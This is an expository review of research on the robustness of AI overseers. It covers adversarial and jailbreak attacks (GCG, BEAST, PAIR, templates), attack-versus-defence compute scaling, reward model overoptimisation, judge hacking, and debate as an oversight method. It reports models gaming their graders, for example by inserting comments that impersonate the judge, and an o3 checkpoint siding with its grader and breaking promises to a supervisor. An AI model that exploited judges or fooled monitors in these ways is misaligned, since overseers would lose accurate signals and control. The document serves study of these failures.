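| Helpful | In which is it more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |

The Helpful and Harmless tasks come closest to an overseer's job, because developers use comparisons like theirs to train reward models. They were also by far the hardest. No model in either family reached 75% on them, and guessing would score about 50%. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether they had.

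All three attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the text. A spam email with some nonsense at the end is still spam, so the right answer stays the same. RandomToken tries random strings. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) chooses tokens using the model's gradients, which requires full access to the model. BEAST is a faster search that needs only the model's outputs.

### Similar accuracy, different robustness

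Larger Pythia models were much more robust on film reviews. GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Accuracy on ordinary texts would not have revealed this difference. On Spam, it was at least 98% for both the smallest and the largest model, which left almost no room for a trend. It rose by about nine points on film reviews and eight on WordLength, but size brought no apparent gain in robustness on WordLength. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have expected the two tasks to behave alike.

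The Spam result compares only two model sizes, and robustness does not change steadily with size, so the result does not mean that larger spam filters are generally weaker. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a post on preliminary results, reported that Pythia models with more than 100 million parameters resisted attacks on Spam markedly better than smaller ones, with a plateau between 100 million and 1 billion.

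The researchers also found that repeating the final training with a different random seed, or starting it from a slightly earlier version of the same model, could change robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Their explanation is that training can end in many different solutions that work about equally well on ordinary texts. These solutions differ in whether they also resist attacks, and a model's size has little to do with which one it reaches. If this is right, two overseers with the same design and benchmark score could differ considerably in robustness, and developers would have to attack each one to find out how robust it is.

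Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. StrongREJECT was the only task on which every increase in size improved robustness. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had been through safety training, from which larger models learn more efficiently. The larger chat models were also much better at the task before any attack, with the smallest refusing 55.6% of harmful requests and the largest 98.1%.

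### What extra attack compute buys

An attacker's results depended on compute much more smoothly than on model size. For most combinations of model and task, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) followed a power law:

odds of success = c × (attack compute)^a

The constants c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. The table shows the formula's predictions for an attack that currently succeeds 1% of the time, using two illustrative values of a.

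| Attack compute | Success rate if a = 1 | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1% | 1% |
| 10× | 9% | 3% |
| 100× | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000× | 91% | 24% |

A 1% success rate in a test can therefore correspond to very different success rates in a real attack, depending on a and on how much more compute the attacker uses. Larger models often had a smaller a, which favours the defender. There were exceptions, such as BEAST attacks on Pythia models in the Spam task, where extra compute helped the attacker more against the larger models.

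Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show how a short search for attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. They trained a retrieval model, which ranks passages by their relevance to a query, to resist small random edits. With a limited search, attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the original model and 9% against the defended one. With a longer and wider search, those rates rose to almost 100% and 78%. The defence still made attacks harder, but it no longer stopped most of them.

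### Training against attacks

Adversarial training made these classifiers more robust, as it had on CIFAR-10. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, so here too it did not indicate how much robustness had changed.

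Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total. Larger models have a clear advantage when attacked texts are scarce, for instance because people have to write them, while smaller models have one when compute is scarce.

Developers rarely know in advance which attack their model will face, so the tests with attacks the model wasn't trained on matter most for oversight. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker attack. Training against random strings helped small models against GCG more than large ones. In the preliminary results, however, only the larger models benefited, so the effect of size on this kind of transfer seems to depend on the details of the test.

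Moving the added string gave a more consistent result. In all the training examples, the string came at the end of the text. When it appeared 90% of the way through a Spam text instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, though Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because it took a lot of compute. Larger models' protection therefore seems to have extended to a slightly different attack but not to a very different one.

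### When both sides double their compute

Both attack and defence improve with compute, so Howe and colleagues asked how much more an attacker needs when the defender spends more. They measured the compute needed to attack one text with a 2% chance of success, after different amounts of adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie near a line, which means that

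attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^s

The exponent s is the slope of the line. When the defender doubles the compute it uses for adversarial training, the attacker has to multiply its own compute by 2^s to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker also has to double its compute. At an illustrative slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only 1.41 times as much, and if the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only 10 times as much.

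The slope was below 1 at every model size in the study, so the attacker's success rate would rise if both sides kept doubling their compute. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

We can't tell from a slope below 1 alone what happens if the defender also moves to larger models. In the study, the lines for larger models were higher, so at the same defence compute, the attacker needed more compute against a larger model. The next table uses invented numbers and a slope of 0.5 for both models.

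| Defence compute | Attack compute needed, small model | Attack compute needed, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 64 | 8 | 32 |

A defender who stays with the small model and raises defence compute from 1 to 4 forces the attacker to raise attack compute from 1 to 2. If the defender also switches to the large model, the attacker has to go from 1 to 8. The attacker's compute then grows faster than the defender's, even though the slope for each model is still 0.5. This is why Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the lines keep moving as models grow.

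Each step of an attack and each step of training takes more compute on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size. If a model ten times as large needed the same number of steps of both kinds, the compute for each would rise tenfold and their ratio would stay the same. For the defender to overtake the attacker, larger models must also become robust in fewer rounds of training or withstand longer attacks. They did need fewer rounds in these experiments, but the defender had not yet overtaken the attacker at any model size tested, so the prediction that it would is an extrapolation.

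The defender also needs to train only once to protect every later verdict, while the attacker must run a new attack on each text. However, a 2% success rate is low only for an attacker who needs one particular text to pass. An attacker who can use any of 50 spam emails can expect one to get through on average.

Better methods could change the slopes as well. Howe and colleagues note that GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and that attacks on a model's internal representations might take less. They left out defences that developers could combine with adversarial training, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

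### Expensive and cheap attacks

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to jailbreak a chat model, meaning to get it to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They compared GCG with two attacks that don't need access to the model's internals. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. JailBroken, which is much simpler, puts the request into ready-made templates. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests. Compute is the average number of arithmetic operations per request, in trillions, by the time half of the attacks had succeeded.

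| Parameters | GCG: compute | GCG: success in 10 steps | PAIR: compute | PAIR: success in 10 steps | JailBroken: compute | JailBroken: success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the resources needed for GCG rose twentyfold and its success rate fell by 26 points. The resources needed for the template attack rose less than threefold, and it still succeeded 94% of the time. Results were nearly the same on a second set of requests that partly overlaps with the first. Greater size therefore protected well against GCG but hardly at all against the template attack, which needs fewer resources and is the one an attacker free to choose would use.

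The success rates are better evidence for this contrast than the compute figures. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so most of the twentyfold increase in GCG's compute comes from running a larger model. The compute figures also include an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks every answer. For the smallest model, the judge accounts for nearly all of the template attack's compute, and because the judge uses the same amount whichever model is attacked, the total rises slowly with model size. Ten steps is also a short run for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128 steps.

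Further training sometimes made models easier to attack. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The other two attacks also succeeded more often after the later stages.

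Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3-4B more resistant to one attack, PAIR, but less resistant to another, GCG. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%, an increase that testing with PAIR alone would have missed. The researchers suggest that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language and so did not cover the odd strings that GCG produces.

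Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, relied on an automated judge that can make mistakes, and compared sizes across only three models from one family. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from several families and found that larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With so few models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. Differences between families were large. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but 30.8% on a Llama model less than half its size.

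### Reward models and safety classifiers

Models built to judge other models' outputs don't become steadily more robust with size either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three strong reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, none of which, as far as they knew, had received adversarial training. The first three attacks in the table succeeded if an edited version of a worse answer scored higher than the better answer. The last succeeded if inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score.

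| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random edits | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most robust against all three kinds of edit. The largest was the most easily misled by an unrelated sentence, although such sentences rarely misled any of the models. There was only one model of each size, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern.

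Developers also use language models as safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten of them on 1,445 prompts, and the smaller version did better in two model families. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Meta's LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

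All ten classifiers did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, 57.2 points, while one Granite model's accuracy fell by only 6.3 points. Every classifier was tested on the same prompts, so an attacker who searched for the weaknesses of a particular one would probably lower its accuracy further.

### When the attacker also becomes more capable

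GCG, BEAST and the templates are fixed procedures. They can use more compute, but unlike a strategic AI, they do not become smarter as AI improves. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied language-model attackers that imitate human testers. Across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, more capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

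Against this kind of attack, a larger overseer is safer if the model it oversees stays the same, but it may be little safer if both models improve together. A large lead in capability also doesn't protect against every attacker. The Go program KataGo, for example, lost games to a much weaker player.

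## Reward models and AI judges under training pressure

Training a language model on the scores of a reward model or AI judge resembles an attack on an image classifier more than any other situation in AI oversight does. Such training is a search for whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In experiments, answers often improve at first and then get worse while the judge's scores keep rising. Larger judges tend to withstand this pressure better, but a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers only roughly predicts how well it will withstand it.

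### How training searches for weaknesses

Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the answers with above-average scores become more likely.
4. The process repeats with new questions, often thousands of times.

An even simpler search, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

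The comparison with image attacks is close but imperfect. An image attack leaves the correct label unchanged, whereas training can improve the answers themselves, and with a mostly accurate judge it will do so for a while. Most image attacks also use the classifier's gradient. Training usually uses only the judge's scores, so it can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to produce it. In an experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a deliberately flawed judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. Exploitation began after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another starting model produced only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

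### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring this kind of exploitation requires knowing how good the answers really are, and asking people to rate every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimisation.

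They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers that the new model gives. The KL divergence plays roughly the same role here as the perturbation budget does for images. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

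Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the results fit

R = d(a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is ad − bd², and its slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). At d = a/b the gain is zero, so the selected answers are no better than the original model's. The next table uses invented constants, with a = 1 and two values of b.

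| Answers sampled (n) | d | True gain if b = 0.25 | True gain if b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the larger b, sampling more than about 147 answers makes the chosen answer worse, while with the smaller b the true gain is still growing at 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000.

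For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(a − b ln d), which peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. With both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, once there were about 2,000 comparisons or more.

Two further results are encouraging for overseers. Proxies with the same error on ordinary comparisons seemed about equally robust, whether their accuracy came from size or from data, although Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. They also compared two language models, one five times as large as the other, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. In this comparison of only two sizes, the larger model did not exploit the proxy more.

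They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They did not expect that their models could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

### Larger judges and more accurate judges

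Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern in a far more capable system. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the model exploited it faster. Adding an opposing critic, as in debate, slowed the exploitation.

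How well a small judge resists exploitation can depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with a fixed copy of the same model as judge. Under three of the four judge prompts they tried, the trained model found ways to get wrong answers accepted. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as it did with an exact checker.

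GPT-4o, a larger model, resisted exploitation better and was less sensitive to the prompt. With GPT-4o as judge, another 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 67% on problems from an integration contest, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A judge can therefore be useful even when it is worse at the task than the model it trains. Qwen 2.5 7B also improved on these problems with a copy of itself as judge, reaching 43%, but the scores are hard to compare because the two judges trained different models. Simonds and colleagues ended the GPT-4o runs early because of the cost, so the model might have found an exploit with longer training. They leave open whether models get better at exploiting judges faster than judges get better at detecting exploitation.

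In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared more judges on a single task. Each judge saw a grade-school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solved 33% of new problems before this training. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Each judge's threshold was set to accept 80% of correct solutions at the start.

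| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
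| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The largest judge in each family did best, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, a higher initial AUC went with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69, uncertainty range −0.94 to −0.14). Even so, every judge ended up accepting far more wrong solutions than its initial error rate would suggest. For the best judge, the share rose from 16% to 47%.

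Most of the accepted solutions contained no strange tricks. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded the same small model for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed at about 33%. So the weaker judges caused the steep declines, but the judges did not cause the lack of improvement. The judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to exploit. Wang could not establish whether a judge's own ability matters more than how much more capable it is than the model being trained.

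Some ways of making a judge more accurate leave it easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied verifiers that compare an answer with the known correct one. Fine-tuning a small verifier raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Yet a model trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged only 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with an untuned verifier. Simple patterns such as empty characters or garbled text easily fooled all the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, while those that gave only a verdict were notably more robust.

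Reasoning did help in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained small judges on the preferences of a larger gold judge. Models trained with non-reasoning judges soon learned to exploit them. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but partly because they had learned to write adversarial answers that also deceived other AI judges. If training can fool the gold judge, then experiments that treat a larger model's judgments as the truth understate the problem.

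### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

Many of these experiments kept the judge fixed during training. Developers can instead collect new human feedback on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. They can also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original version. Defenders of this approach argue that a reward model only needs to be right about the answers the current model gives. When the model learns to exploit the reward model, people mark down the resulting answers, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that developers need more feedback.

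How much more feedback is needed depends on how well corrections generalise. If marking down one flattering but wrong answer teaches the reward model to recognise flattery in general, a few rounds may be enough. If nearly every exploit needed its own correction, people could not keep up. Gleave's proviso that the people giving feedback must not be fooled themselves also applies here.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives a prediction. Suppose that k rounds of fresh feedback divide the total distance d into equal parts, and that a and b stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and together they give

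R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Fresh feedback therefore adds bd ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of feedback with small models and a gold judge in place of people. After one round, optimising the model too far made its gold score negative. After four rounds, models that restarted from the original version each time kept a positive score even under strong optimisation. Training the reward model on feedback from all rounds worked best. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

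When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest model instead of restarting, that model often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. Restarting avoids this but discards what the model has learned so far.

The evidence for the drift penalty is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the model scored no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. A penalty can keep training from going past the peak gold score, but setting it correctly requires knowing roughly where that peak is, and outside an experiment there is no gold judge to measure it.

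Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for setting the limit. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

The permitted KL divergence, K, should be roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons that people have made. If K is much smaller, the model being trained misses possible gains, while a much larger K risks letting it exploit errors in the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only ln 2, or about 0.7.

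They tested the effect of feedback by varying the number of comparisons, M, up to 300,000. In the main experiment, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, ln M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. The diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula. If the square-root formula holds and feedback is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

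Another proposal is to drop the reward model and use direct alignment methods, which train the language model directly on people's preferences, so there is no separate judge to exploit. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these models also get worse when trained too far. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

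Fresh feedback makes exploitation less severe, and it may be enough for moderate amounts of training. However, Wolf and colleagues treated the gold judge's labels as correct by definition, so we can learn little from their results about overseers that make errors. New feedback from such overseers would carry their errors into every new reward model.

### When fooling the overseer earns extra reward

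*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with such overseers, based on the word game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a simple program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hits a bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed before that.

The researchers trained the model on the scores of simulated overseers with known flaws. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, a biased one underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue, and a lazy one skipped two of the six good words. In some runs, the model also earned extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer scored higher than a flawless one would.

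| Overseer | Extra reward for fooling it | True score | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | With or without | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy | No | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Lazy | Yes | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | No | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| Negligent | Yes | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | No | 2.69 | 4.26 |
| Biased | Yes | 1.46 | 3.94 |

With the negligent overseer, the extra reward lowered the true score by 38% but the overseer's score by only 5%, so someone watching only the overseer's score would have noticed almost nothing. Ordinary training, without the extra reward, had already exploited the overseer but still produced fairly good clues, because good clues also scored well. That experiment alone would have made the overseer look much safer than it was against a model that tries to fool it.

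The researchers also trained a second model to point out bad words that the program might guess. The negligent overseer then no longer had to look for bad words itself. This fully made up for its negligence, and the true score was 2.87 even with the extra reward. The second model did not make up for bias, because the biased overseer still had to decide whether each objection was valid, and the extra reward lowered the true score from 2.60 to 2.40.

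These flaws are much simpler than those of people or AI judges. Measuring the extra reward also requires a flawless overseer for comparison, which developers lack for the tasks they most want to oversee. The method is still useful as a stress test on tasks where the right answer is known.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the Codenames experiment, the researchers supplied the incentive to fool the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also teach a model to think about its grader, the system that scores its outputs in training. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

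In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to tell whether a model sides with its grader over its developers. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. The first copy read that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second read the reverse. If the copies then behave differently in the way the grader supposedly prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

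They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
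|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly to these beliefs in a test that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports. Other tests used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

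These results come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. They also depend on artificial documents, which may influence a model in unintended ways. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

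If the trend is general, it weakens the case for relying on fresh feedback. A model that follows its grader will change its behaviour when people penalise an exploit, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may have learned only what the grader rewards in that setting. It could then behave well where it expects people to check but still break its promises elsewhere.

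## Debate and weak-to-strong training: better oversight with stronger models

In several experiments, oversight improved when the overseen models were stronger. Judges chose the right answer more often after reading arguments by more persuasive AI debaters, and strong models learned to outperform the weaker models that supervised them. These are the most encouraging results on oversight so far, but most come from models that defended a wrong answer only because researchers asked them to, or that had no reason to mislead anyone.

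### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone. A typical version goes like this:

1. Two copies of a strong model receive a question with two possible answers. Each copy has to defend one of them.
2. Both write an argument at the same time.
3. Each reads the other's argument and writes a reply. There are usually three rounds in all.
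4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
5. In training, the algorithm rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Debate relies on the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. If so, models trained to win would tend to tell the truth. One known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to check.

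Many experiments leave out the last step. Researchers prompt existing models to debate and measure how often the judge is right. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

### Judges who could not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked each quotation that matched the story's text, and the judge was told to trust only those. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one.

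| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

With debate, people who had never seen the story did almost as well as people who had read it. They also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

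Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill. They built 20 debaters from four language models, using different ways of selecting and improving drafts, and gave each an Elo rating based on a tournament. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge reached more accurate verdicts if that debater was rated higher. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The trend reversed when a single consultant argued without an opponent, and more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

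It also depended on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues note that without one, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also a light form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 1.8 by the formula for best-of-n sampling in the previous section.

### Nine tasks and weaker judges

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial way to weaken the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. The study used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four judges.

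Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. A judge who answers the question alone is harder to beat. The table compares debate with that baseline on the text-only tasks.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
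| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Stronger debaters again raised judge accuracy, but only slightly, and most clearly when the judge could not see the article. On the other tasks, accuracy was similar regardless of the debaters' strength. Part of the large effect that Khan and colleagues found may therefore come from skilled debaters picking better quotations, which helps less when the judge already has all the information.

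Another result matters more for training. When a lone consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to agree with a wrong choice as with a right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but did somewhat worse when the choice was right.

Newer models show larger benefits in some pairings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution, and another could agree or disagree with it. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with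 a simpler prompt. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In all three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critique. For one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims before relying on debate.

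### Debaters trained to win

Prompted debaters may not be true adversaries, since nobody has trained them to get a wrong answer past the judge. *Anthropic fall 2023 debate progress update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) partly addresses this objection. It describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2, with the same kind of hidden story. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward increased with how much the judge favoured its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

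| Training step | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without seeing the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters gained about 100 Elo points, according to slides from a talk by Sam Bowman, who helped design this research programme (Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*). That is enough to win 64% of debates against an opponent with the earlier rating. The judge's accuracy rose even though the debaters on the wrong side also became more effective.

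However, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge during the same 50 steps, using the correct answers, which developers will not have for the questions where they most need oversight. Strengthening the debaters had no clear effect by itself on the judge's accuracy, so the judge's own training probably explains much of the gain. Differences in skill between the two debaters affected accuracy considerably, though less after the judge's training. The protocol works best when the debater with the right answer is at least as skilled as its opponent.

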